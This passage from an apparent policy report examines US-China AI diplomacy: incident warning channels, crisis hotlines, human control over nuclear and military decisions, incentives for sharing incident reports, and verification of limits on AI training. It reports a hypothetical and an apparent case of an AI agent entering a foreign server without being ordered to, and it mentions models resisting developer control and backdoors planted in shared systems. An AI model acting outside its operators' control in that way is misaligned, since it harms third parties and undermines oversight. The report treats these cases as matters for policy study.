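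The governments could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which warnings a duty officer may send without seeking approval. Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building something more formal later, which seems sensible if the contacts have this authority. A few incidents should go to more senior officials at once. Sisson said one affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders.

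The first message could be short. In the June case with a Chinese server, the sender might report that an American company's model had entered a particular machine at a particular time during a test, that nobody had ordered it to, and that the company had shut the model down. The message should also include what the sender doesn't yet know and when the next message will come. A warning sent within an hour will probably contain mistakes, and if the sender corrects an honest mistake without explaining it, the mistake could look like a lie.

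Beijing would also need to know that the message came from the US government. AI can now imitate an official's voice, so a phone call from a familiar person is not enough. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 used coding tapes that each government delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. The modern equivalent would be encryption keys exchanged in person, with regular test messages. This system would prove who sent a warning, but not that the warning was true.

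A Chinese officer would then acknowledge the message and pass it to the health agency's technicians, who could check whether the intruder had left. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a warning. At a minimum, the receiver could promise to acknowledge every message within an hour and to ask questions before retaliating, without promising to believe the message.

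Follow-up would take longer. Beijing would want to know how the model got in and whether it had copied anything. OpenAI might refuse to hand over logs that revealed trade secrets or exposed it to lawsuits, and the Chinese agency might not want to say what was on its server. But even after the danger has passed, some record is useful. Yuyuan Tantian argued that without a collection of reported cases, the governments could not learn how the risks were changing.

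### What earlier lines suggest

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to deliver and translate. The following year, the two governments set up a hotline that carried written messages by teleprinter. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other had time to translate and think before answering.

The United States once used its hotline with Moscow for a purpose very close to that of an AI warning channel. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were going only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders might have thought that the United States was entering the war.

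The nuclear risk reduction centres are probably a better model for everyday work. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set them up in 1987 and opened one in each capital the next year, staffed day and night. The centres exchange notices in agreed formats, mostly about routine matters such as missile launches. This regular traffic keeps the staff in practice and lets them notice at once if the link fails. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. The link has stayed in use even when relations were very bad. In November 2024 Russia used it to notify Washington shortly before firing a new type of missile at Ukraine.

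The record of crisis lines between Washington and Beijing is worse. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, American officials spent hours trying to get their Chinese counterparts to take a call. Beijing suspended the military hotline in August 2022 because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The governments agreed that November to reopen the military line but have rarely used it.

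The equipment worked in these cases. The usual explanation is that Chinese officers cannot say much until the leadership has decided on a position, and that Beijing uses silence to show displeasure. Some Chinese officials have also feared that crisis lines make American patrols near China safer, and so more frequent.

These problems should be less severe for AI warnings. A duty officer can acknowledge a written notice about a runaway agent without taking a position on Taiwan, while a minister on the telephone might find that hard. Exchanging technical messages regularly would also make replying more of a habit. But Beijing could still suspend the whole channel during a political dispute, as it did with the military line, and an AI accident would be especially easy to misread at such a time.

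### The military memorandum

On 26 September China announced that the US and Chinese militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported. China presented the agreement separately from the eight results of the Washington summit. The White House did not list it, and the Pentagon had not publicly confirmed it by the following day, according to UDN.

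The idea had some precedent. In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and deescalate" problems (Pritchett, 2025, *US, China agree to open direct military hotline after Xi-Trump summit*). The two militaries had also signed memoranda in 2014 on notifying each other of major military activities and on safe behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet.

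China did not say whether the new memorandum would create a hotline, set procedures for existing lines or define which events should trigger a call. People familiar with the talks described a three-level system for presidents, ministers and front-line commanders, according to World Journal's *北京稱中美將簽軍事備忘錄 沒說是否建立新熱線 華府未證實*. The system's most important part would be a direct link between the US Indo-Pacific Command and China's Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for operations around Taiwan.

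US and Chinese officials discussed additional channels at the early November meeting of their crisis communication working group. A Pentagon director and a Chinese senior colonel led the delegations, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* shows that China's Defence Ministry gave its account ten days later, in answer to a question.

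The main delay seems to be in Washington. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about how much the memorandum should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, a summary of South China Morning Post reporting. Experts in the same report said existing arrangements suit accidental collisions at sea or in the air, but not a large crisis over Taiwan or nuclear weapons. On 3 December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) cited the previous month's reports of slow progress and did not mention a signing.

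Other military contacts have improved while the memorandum has progressed slowly. In July a Pentagon official, Alvaro Smith, said communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Commanders from the two regional headquarters met in Canada in late August, ending a two-year break.

Xinhua's report of the September announcement does not mention AI, and nobody has explained how the memorandum and the incident channel would work together. If a software failure sent a Chinese naval drone toward an American ship, the event would be both a military emergency and an AI incident. The ship's captain would need an answer in minutes, so the military line would be the better choice, with the AI channel used later to explain the fault. The governments should decide in advance which channel to use first.

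### Could a warning reveal secrets or deceive?

Trump told reporters in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News reported. He was talking about AI cooperation in general, but the same worry applies to warnings. If Washington told Beijing that an American agent had broken into a hospital network, Chinese officials would learn what the model could do and perhaps which software flaw it had used. American officials have a particular reason to be careful about revealing flaws, because since 2021 China has required technology companies to report new ones to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft has linked that rule to greater use of undisclosed flaws by Chinese state hackers.

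A government could also lie. It might break into a network on purpose and, if caught, call the attack an accident. It might send a false warning to see how fast the other side reacted and which systems it rushed to protect.

The first problem is manageable if the messages stay short. Chan has said cooperation might begin with limited technical information that leaves out sensitive details, EconoTimes reported. When an agent has entered a Chinese server, the Chinese side already has much of the evidence. The American warning would mainly add whose agent it was and that nobody had sent it there. The warning could identify the affected machine without explaining how the agent got in. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well both governments protect sensitive information.

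Deception is harder to rule out, but the country receiving a warning could verify parts of it. If Washington warned Beijing of an intrusion, Chinese technicians could check whether it began and ended when Washington said it did. A government could use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident, but it can already do that through its ambassador. The channel would also keep a record of past warnings, so repeated claims of accidents in the same power grid would not be believed.

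These replies are weaker for an incident that never leaves the laboratory. The other government would have no evidence of its own to check, and the warning would reveal much more about the sender's most advanced work. It makes sense to leave such incidents out of the channel at first, even though an early warning may matter most when a model has started to resist its developers' control.

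## Human control over nuclear and other military decisions

The US and Chinese governments have made statements about decisions that should not be left to machines. Before 2026, their presidents had made matching statements on only one such decision, the use of nuclear weapons. They did so in Lima on 16 November 2024.

### The Lima statement

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English version of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) words this the same way, except that the presidents "stressed" the need. The American readout also has a sentence about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China left that sentence out of its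 first account but included a close equivalent a few hours later in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

American officials had wanted something like this since at least June 2023, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, proposed in a speech that nuclear powers keep a human in the decision loop. At the time, Chinese officials were refusing even to discuss limits on their nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Heise online's *USA and China* reports that Beijing cancelled a meeting on nuclear arms control in July 2024 to protest an American arms sale to Taiwan.

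Sullivan (2026) recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the one sentence took more than a year to negotiate, though he said "nearly a year" in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026). Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing had to differ openly with Moscow. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the result as hard-won, but China had turned down a stronger version two months earlier at a summit on military AI in Seoul.

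The Seoul text, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would cover the satellites and radars that detect a launch, the software used to judge whether a warning is real, and any program that ranks a president's options. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so either country could automate everything before it and still comply, as long as a person gave the order. The Lima statement also sets no rule for conventional weapons beyond the general sentence about prudence.

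These omissions matter because automation is most tempting in early warning and decision support. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a Pentagon plan to connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. AI would sort the information so that commanders could decide faster. One of the plan's five priorities is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. The Pentagon says China is building the satellites and radars it would need to launch its missiles before incoming ones land. Launching that early would leave Chinese leaders only minutes to judge a warning.

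### Whether Lima mattered

The statement did not require either government to give up anything it wanted to do. The United States had adopted a stricter policy in 2022, when it promised to keep a human "in the loop" both for informing the president's nuclear decisions and for carrying them out. China's leaders allow very few people to authorize a launch and had no reason to give that authority to software. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so, according to The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each would have followed the policy whatever the other did.

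Sullivan defended the agreement by arguing that two nuclear powers with advanced AI had to start somewhere, and that being unable to agree on anything was itself a long-term risk. That is reasonable, but officials have done very little to build on the agreement. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, noted at the time that it was unclear whether more talks would follow. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. Private experts have done more. NTI (2026), an American nuclear-risk organisation, reports unofficial US-China workshops in 2024 and 2025 on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, with a third planned in Beijing for about October 2026.

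In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9. The United States voted against the resolution, and none of the other nuclear weapons states, including China, supported it, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies. The vote also suggests limits to what the two governments would accept, but it doesn't clearly show their views on AI, because the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), begins by calling for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers often oppose such texts.

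The American "in the loop" policy has continued under a new president. In May 2026 the Trump administration repeated it in a report for a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, again including the word "informing". The Lima statement probably changed no weapon system, but China has accepted its wording, and later negotiators could extend it. The obvious next request is to add "informing". The United States already applies that standard to itself, so only China would be making a concession.

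### What is known about Shenzhen

The November 2026 claim is broader than the Lima statement and rests on much weaker evidence. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Straits Times reported that he said later in the interview that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

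These versions differ in scope. If an admiral orders an attack and a drone boat then picks its own target, that would break a rule about "any military decisions" but not a rule about launching major operations. Both armed forces surely already do what the narrower rule would require.

China's account has no equivalent. Xi's call to keep AI under human control did not refer to military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also presents the call as his own remark, but describes the plan for a more stable relationship as something "the two sides agreed".

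Trump's public remarks don't settle the matter either. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and that the White House did not respond when The Epoch Times asked about the military agreement. That same week, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable. The detailed summary of the declaration in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* does not mention AI.

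Bessent, who was in the room, described an agreement on military decisions, and Xi spoke in favour of human control over AI in general. The public record does not show whether Xi accepted a rule about military decisions, how it was worded or which decisions it covered. The written statements do not mention the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

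Bessent's claim is still plausible. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China had already called for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. Xi could have agreed to Bessent's version without changing Chinese policy. But until Beijing confirms the claim, or Washington at least puts it in writing, it is safer to treat it as one official's description of a conversation.

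### What each government has signed or declined

Both governments have longer records on military AI in meetings with other countries. Much of this diplomacy has taken place at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which began in The Hague in 2023. The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit. The declaration lists non-binding commitments on matters such as testing, training and the ability to switch a system off, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it.

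| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US Political Declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Has not endorsed |
| UN committee resolution on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | Voted for | Abstained |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed |
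| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Voted against | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Voted against | Did not support |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Declined | Declined |

China signed the very general call to action in The Hague but declined the more specific texts that followed. The Seoul blueprint was not legally binding (Fortune, 2024), so China was not avoiding a legal duty. It may have objected to the nuclear clause or to a process led by American allies.

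China now looks more cooperative than the United States at the UN, but mostly because the American position has changed. In 2024 a UN committee approved a resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against, according to the United Nations. In December 2025 the United States joined Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi in voting against a successor resolution in the General Assembly, although the text mainly arranged for informal exchanges in Geneva. The American delegation warned against a global regime that would impose "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

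### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva decision

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. American policy does not ban such weapons, but a Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain systems before development and again before use. The United States has preferred voluntary standards to a treaty.

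China has said it supports banning a very narrow class of weapon. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it called a weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, worked without human control throughout its mission, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and expanded its own abilities by learning. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a drone that chose its own targets but could be switched off.

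Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for 13 years under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In November 2025, a large majority of countries asked the Geneva group to complete the elements of an agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen summit, the convention's members agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement.

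The convention works by consensus, so neither the United States nor China can have blocked the decision. Either could still block the result, or weaken it until it prohibited only weapons that nobody plans to build. The result would not cover nuclear weapons in any case.

The US and Chinese armed forces are both buying more autonomous systems. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The Pentagon wants the command operating by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly has proposed two bills to preserve human accountability and skills as the forces adopt AI, but Congress has passed neither, Frudd reports.

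China's military has made "intelligentised" warfare, its term for fighting with AI, a central aim of its modernisation. It showed uncrewed aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent does. American planners want the same thing. Having a person check each AI recommendation slows decisions, so a strict rule on human control would require both sides to give up some of the speed they want, which the Lima statement did not.

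### Why "human control" is hard to define and check

Specialists usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected and authorised the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks on its own but a person can stop it. In a fully automated system, nobody can authorise the target or stop the attack. The phrase "human control" could describe either of the first two, and Bessent's word "involved" is even looser.

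Having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee the right decision. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified an approaching aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, so it appeared to be heading for the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they could see less of the airspace than they should have because some of their communications equipment had not arrived. They fired, killing two British airmen returning to base in a Tornado jet.

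People made that decision, so they were in the loop under the usual definition. But they had little time, and almost all their information came from the machine. Liao fears that the same will happen on a larger scale, and that commanders under the pressure of war will rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

Better wording would help a little. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment", because these phrases focus attention on what the person actually does. Russia rejects "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that the law does not define it. Both points are fair. A usable definition would have to specify how long the operator has to decide, what other information the operator can see and whether refusing is a realistic choice,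 and the answers would be different for a missile battery's operator and a president.

Checking compliance would be harder. A Patriot can also fire automatically, and switching modes does not physically alter the launcher. A foreign inspector could watch an operator approve every shot in an exercise without learning which mode the crew would use in a war. Governments keep nuclear command systems more secret than almost anything else, and *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* predicts that verification will remain daunting even with highly intrusive measures.

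Officials could still find out whether they mean the same thing by "human control". Liao complains that there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or widen a war, and wants governments to do this "homework" first. They could start with the Tornado case, and each say whether a decision made in a minute, using one screen, counts as human control.

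## Which kinds of AI cooperation are safe between rivals

American and Chinese officials could compare their views of the Tornado accident without revealing anything important. Most other cooperation is riskier. For example, a government that reports its own AI accidents can expose a weakness, so two governments may keep quiet even when both would gain from exchanging reports.

### Why both sides might hide their incidents

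Suppose each government has one AI incident a year to report. A report harms the sender by an amount c, because it embarrasses a company or reveals a weakness. It benefits the other government by an amount b, because that government can look for the same fault at home. If b is larger than c and both report, each gains b − c. But each would avoid the harm c by hiding its own incident, whatever the other did. If they face this choice only once, both hide their incidents and gain nothing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

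Governments that expect to deal with each other again have more reason to report incidents. Suppose that each will stop reporting for good once it catches the other hiding one. The number δ (delta), between 0 and 1, measures how much a gain next year counts compared with the same gain today. A government that hides one report saves c now but loses the net benefit of sharing, b − c, in every later year. That loss is worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) today. Sharing lasts if the loss is at least as large as the saving, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

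If the other government discovers a hidden incident only with probability p, the expected loss falls to p times its full amount, and the condition becomes δ ≥ c/(c + p(b − c)). With b = 10 and c = 4, the minimum δ is 0.4 when discovery is certain and about 0.73 when the chance of discovery is one in four.

The value of δ depends on both patience and the chance that the exchange will still exist next year. The AI talks lapsed for 28 months after Geneva, and Beijing once suspended a military hotline. If both governments saw a 30% chance each year that a political quarrel would end the exchange, δ could be at most 0.7, even if they were perfectly patient. That is just below the 0.73 threshold, so both would hide.

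In the model, each government cares only about its own gains, but rivals also care about who is ahead. If each also counted half of the other's gain as its own loss, and half of the other's loss as its own gain, it would lose 9 instead of 4 by sending a report (4 plus half of 10) and gain 12 instead of 10 by receiving one (10 plus half of 4). The minimum δ would then be 0.75 even if every hidden incident came to light.

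The model also leaves out other important factors. The two sides may not lose equally by sharing, since the United States is ahead and may expect to reveal more than it learns. Companies may hide incidents from their own governments. A government might also send a false report or wrongly accuse the other of hiding something. In the model, one such mistake would end the exchange permanently, but real governments would do better to ask questions before ending it.

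Reporting an incident can benefit the government that sends the report as well as the one that receives it. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. Governments are therefore more likely to report accidents that cross the border than those that stay inside a laboratory.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar dilemma over safety in general, in which countries acting alone skimp on checking their AI systems to keep up with rivals. It proposes that democracies open their markets only to AI that meets verifiable safety standards. This might influence Chinese companies that want to sell abroad, but Beijing would probably see it as another exclusive bloc.

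### What each form of cooperation gives away

The table ranks five forms of cooperation, starting with the one that usually gives away least.

| Form of cooperation | What a government gives away | Lower-risk version | Higher-risk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared risk assessments | Its view of the dangers | A joint review of published research | An estimate of how exposed its own power grid is |
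| Test methods | How its experts get the most out of a model | Tests for false or biased answers | Tests for hacking or weapons knowledge |
| Incident reports | What its models did and which controls failed | Notice that an agent entered a foreign server | An account of a failure inside a laboratory |
| Joint safety research | Know-how, and perhaps access to its systems | Openly published work on verification | Shared computers or software |
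| Limits on training | Some of the AI it could have built | A ban on building AI for biological weapons | A cap on computing power for all large models |

Differences within a row can be larger than differences between rows. A test of whether a model can hack into a power station reveals more than a two-line notice about an AI agent acting outside its operator's control.

Much of the reasoning behind the first four rows comes from Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*. They identified four ways joint work on safety could backfire: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system). They then considered how far each danger applied to four areas of work.

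They judged two areas easier than the others: research on verification, and shared protocols, such as an agreed definition of an AI incident. Verification mostly confirms claims already made, so it need not reveal much new information, and protocols record what both sides already know. They judged shared infrastructure and evaluations harder. Shared infrastructure, such as a computing cluster for safety research, could also be used to train dangerous models. A rival can learn from evaluations how to improve a model, because testers look for ways to draw out its best performance. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and developers have since built it into products.

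Bucknall and colleagues put incident standards among the easier subjects and evaluations among the harder ones, which appears to contradict the table. But they were considering the rules for reporting incidents. Two governments can agree on a reporting form without revealing anything, and they disclose sensitive information only when they fill it in.

The paper's 22 authors reasoned through each combination without measuring the risks, and they did not compare the benefits. All of them gave Western affiliations, so they may underrate Beijing's worries. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a backdoor, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Shared software would face the same suspicion. Bucknall's group suggests developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws in them.

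American and Chinese researchers already do some joint research without their governments. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common home of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of those papers have no foreign co-author.

### Where the two countries' documents agree

Even low-risk cooperation needs a subject that both governments care about. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the documents line by line and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy they discussed. Two authors then graded the agreement on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

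They found strong agreement that AI systems should be reliable and that users should know more about how they work. Both countries also favoured consulting companies and academics, and using AI to improve safety. Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, testing and outside audits. It was weak on privacy, liability, disclosure, and risk assessment as a tool of domestic regulation. The weak agreement on risk assessment does not rule out a joint review of the science, which would impose no duties on companies.

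Agreement was therefore strongest on fairly harmless subjects. The moderate grades also hide some real differences. One state-linked Chinese test included questions about hazardous chemicals, but classed them as "content security", along with gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI focused on whether a model made weapons easier to build than they already were with the internet. A Chinese draft standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons in 2024, but a later draft removed the reference.

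The American side of the comparison is also partly out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Some of the common ground may have returned in June 2026, when Trump issued an order and a memorandum on AI security. According to Xiao, these emphasise testing frontier models.

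*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of scientists from several countries, builds on the work of Bucknall's group. It compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. It lists certain risk evaluations as suitable for cooperation, a slightly more hopeful view than Bucknall's group took.

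The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) is more useful as evidence of Chinese views. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation, and the Chinese scientist Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. Contributors came from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as well as European research groups. The report calls for coordinated testing, incident reporting, and ways to check whether developers keep their safety commitments. It does not represent the views of any institution or country, so it does not show that Beijing would accept inspectors.

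Its survey also found a practical obstacle, since fewer than 30% of the 24 countries (seven at most) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Checking limits on computing power and training

A limit on training would require each government to concede the most, so each would want good evidence that the other was keeping to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks for inspectors, who must check that declared chips are being used as their owner says and that nobody is using undeclared ones.

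Outsiders can already find most large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is distinctive. Smaller sites are harder to identify, since a site with 1,000 chips has coolers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government disguised its sites, even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

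Inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory, since so few companies make them. This works better for future chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips would remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. China would also have to declare its smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of its computing power. That would give American prosecutors evidence, so an agreement might need an amnesty.

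The strictest proposals call for checks on AI training at scales far below what satellites can detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and others, would require monitoring of training runs starting at 10²² operations, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week, and would ban runs above 10²⁴. At the same speed, 1,600 H100s would reach that limit in about a week, in a building that satellites might well miss.

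Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. With the owner's consent, inspectors could attach sensors to the power supply, record the traffic between chips, or use security features inside the chips. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to one Nvidia chip and first recorded its permitted work. The monitor then caught all 188 test episodes of training hidden among that work, typically within three seconds. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single chip running a small model. Also, if the owner secretly trains a model during the first recording, the monitor may later accept training as normal.

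Most other hardware methods are further from use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that both sides could trust to record a cluster's network traffic. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Counters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but a government would have to trust the companies, and the records leave out chips that developers own.

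Whistleblowers, interviews and spies can also help detect violations with little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance fairly soon. How much assurance they provide depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. But AI systems are taking over more of the research, so a secret project may soon need fewer people who could reveal it.

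Limits on research would be even harder to check than limits on training. According to evidence that Scher cites, about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. Testing ideas at full scale takes many more chips, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing those later tests.

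In the incentive model, weak detection makes an agreement of this kind harder to sustain. Suppose that restraint lowers each side's own payoff by 8 instead of 4, still raises the other's by 10, and that a breach has a one in ten chance of discovery. The agreement then holds only if δ is at least about 0.98. Even this threshold may be too low, because the model treats each breach as small, whereas one secret training run could produce an AI system that changes who is ahead.

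### The September 2026 argument over slowing down

On 23 September 2026, the day Xi arrived in Washington, the heads of three AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. Two of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, had already called for slower AI development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents, as Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating* reports. Starting with such a ban makes sense because no government would openly defend using AI to make biological weapons. But the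 ban would be easier to agree on than to verify, since a weapons project could use a small computer or an already downloaded open-weight model.

Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He told the council that AI companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again, and that competition was no excuse for rash decisions. Amodei promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

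The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, argued at the same meeting that the race results from companies' own choices. He is right that nobody forces a company to train its next model. But each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so they may all race even if they would all prefer a slower pace. A promise by one company needs no treaty or inspectors, but it will be harder to keep when a competitor catches up.

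Trump had rejected the idea the day before. He told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, and that he was "not going to stifle growth", according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. A long lead would weaken his argument, because a country that had one could slow down for a few months and still be ahead. Slowing down is most dangerous for a country with a short lead, which is closer to what measurements of Chinese and American models show.

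China's public position on slowing AI development is unclear. When the UN Security Council first discussed AI in 2023, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and Xi spoke in Washington of keeping it under human control. Neither statement commits China to a slower pace. Beijing also has reason to be suspicious of a slowdown, since one that kept everyone in their current position would leave China behind.

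Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected in defense of open models. His staff had used a Chinese open model against OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on closed American models hindered their work. According to Roytburg, Delangue told the council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. She adds that a few well-funded companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both sell closed models.

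Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, raised a related objection for developing countries. Its foreign minister wanted people to keep control over AI, but warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

These objections are strong against rules that restrict who may use AI, but weaker against a limit on the very largest training runs, which would not affect existing open models and would affect hardly any developer in Pakistan. Poorer countries would still have to wait longer for better models and trust the leading companies not to use the pause to strengthen their position.

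### Limits or parallel practice

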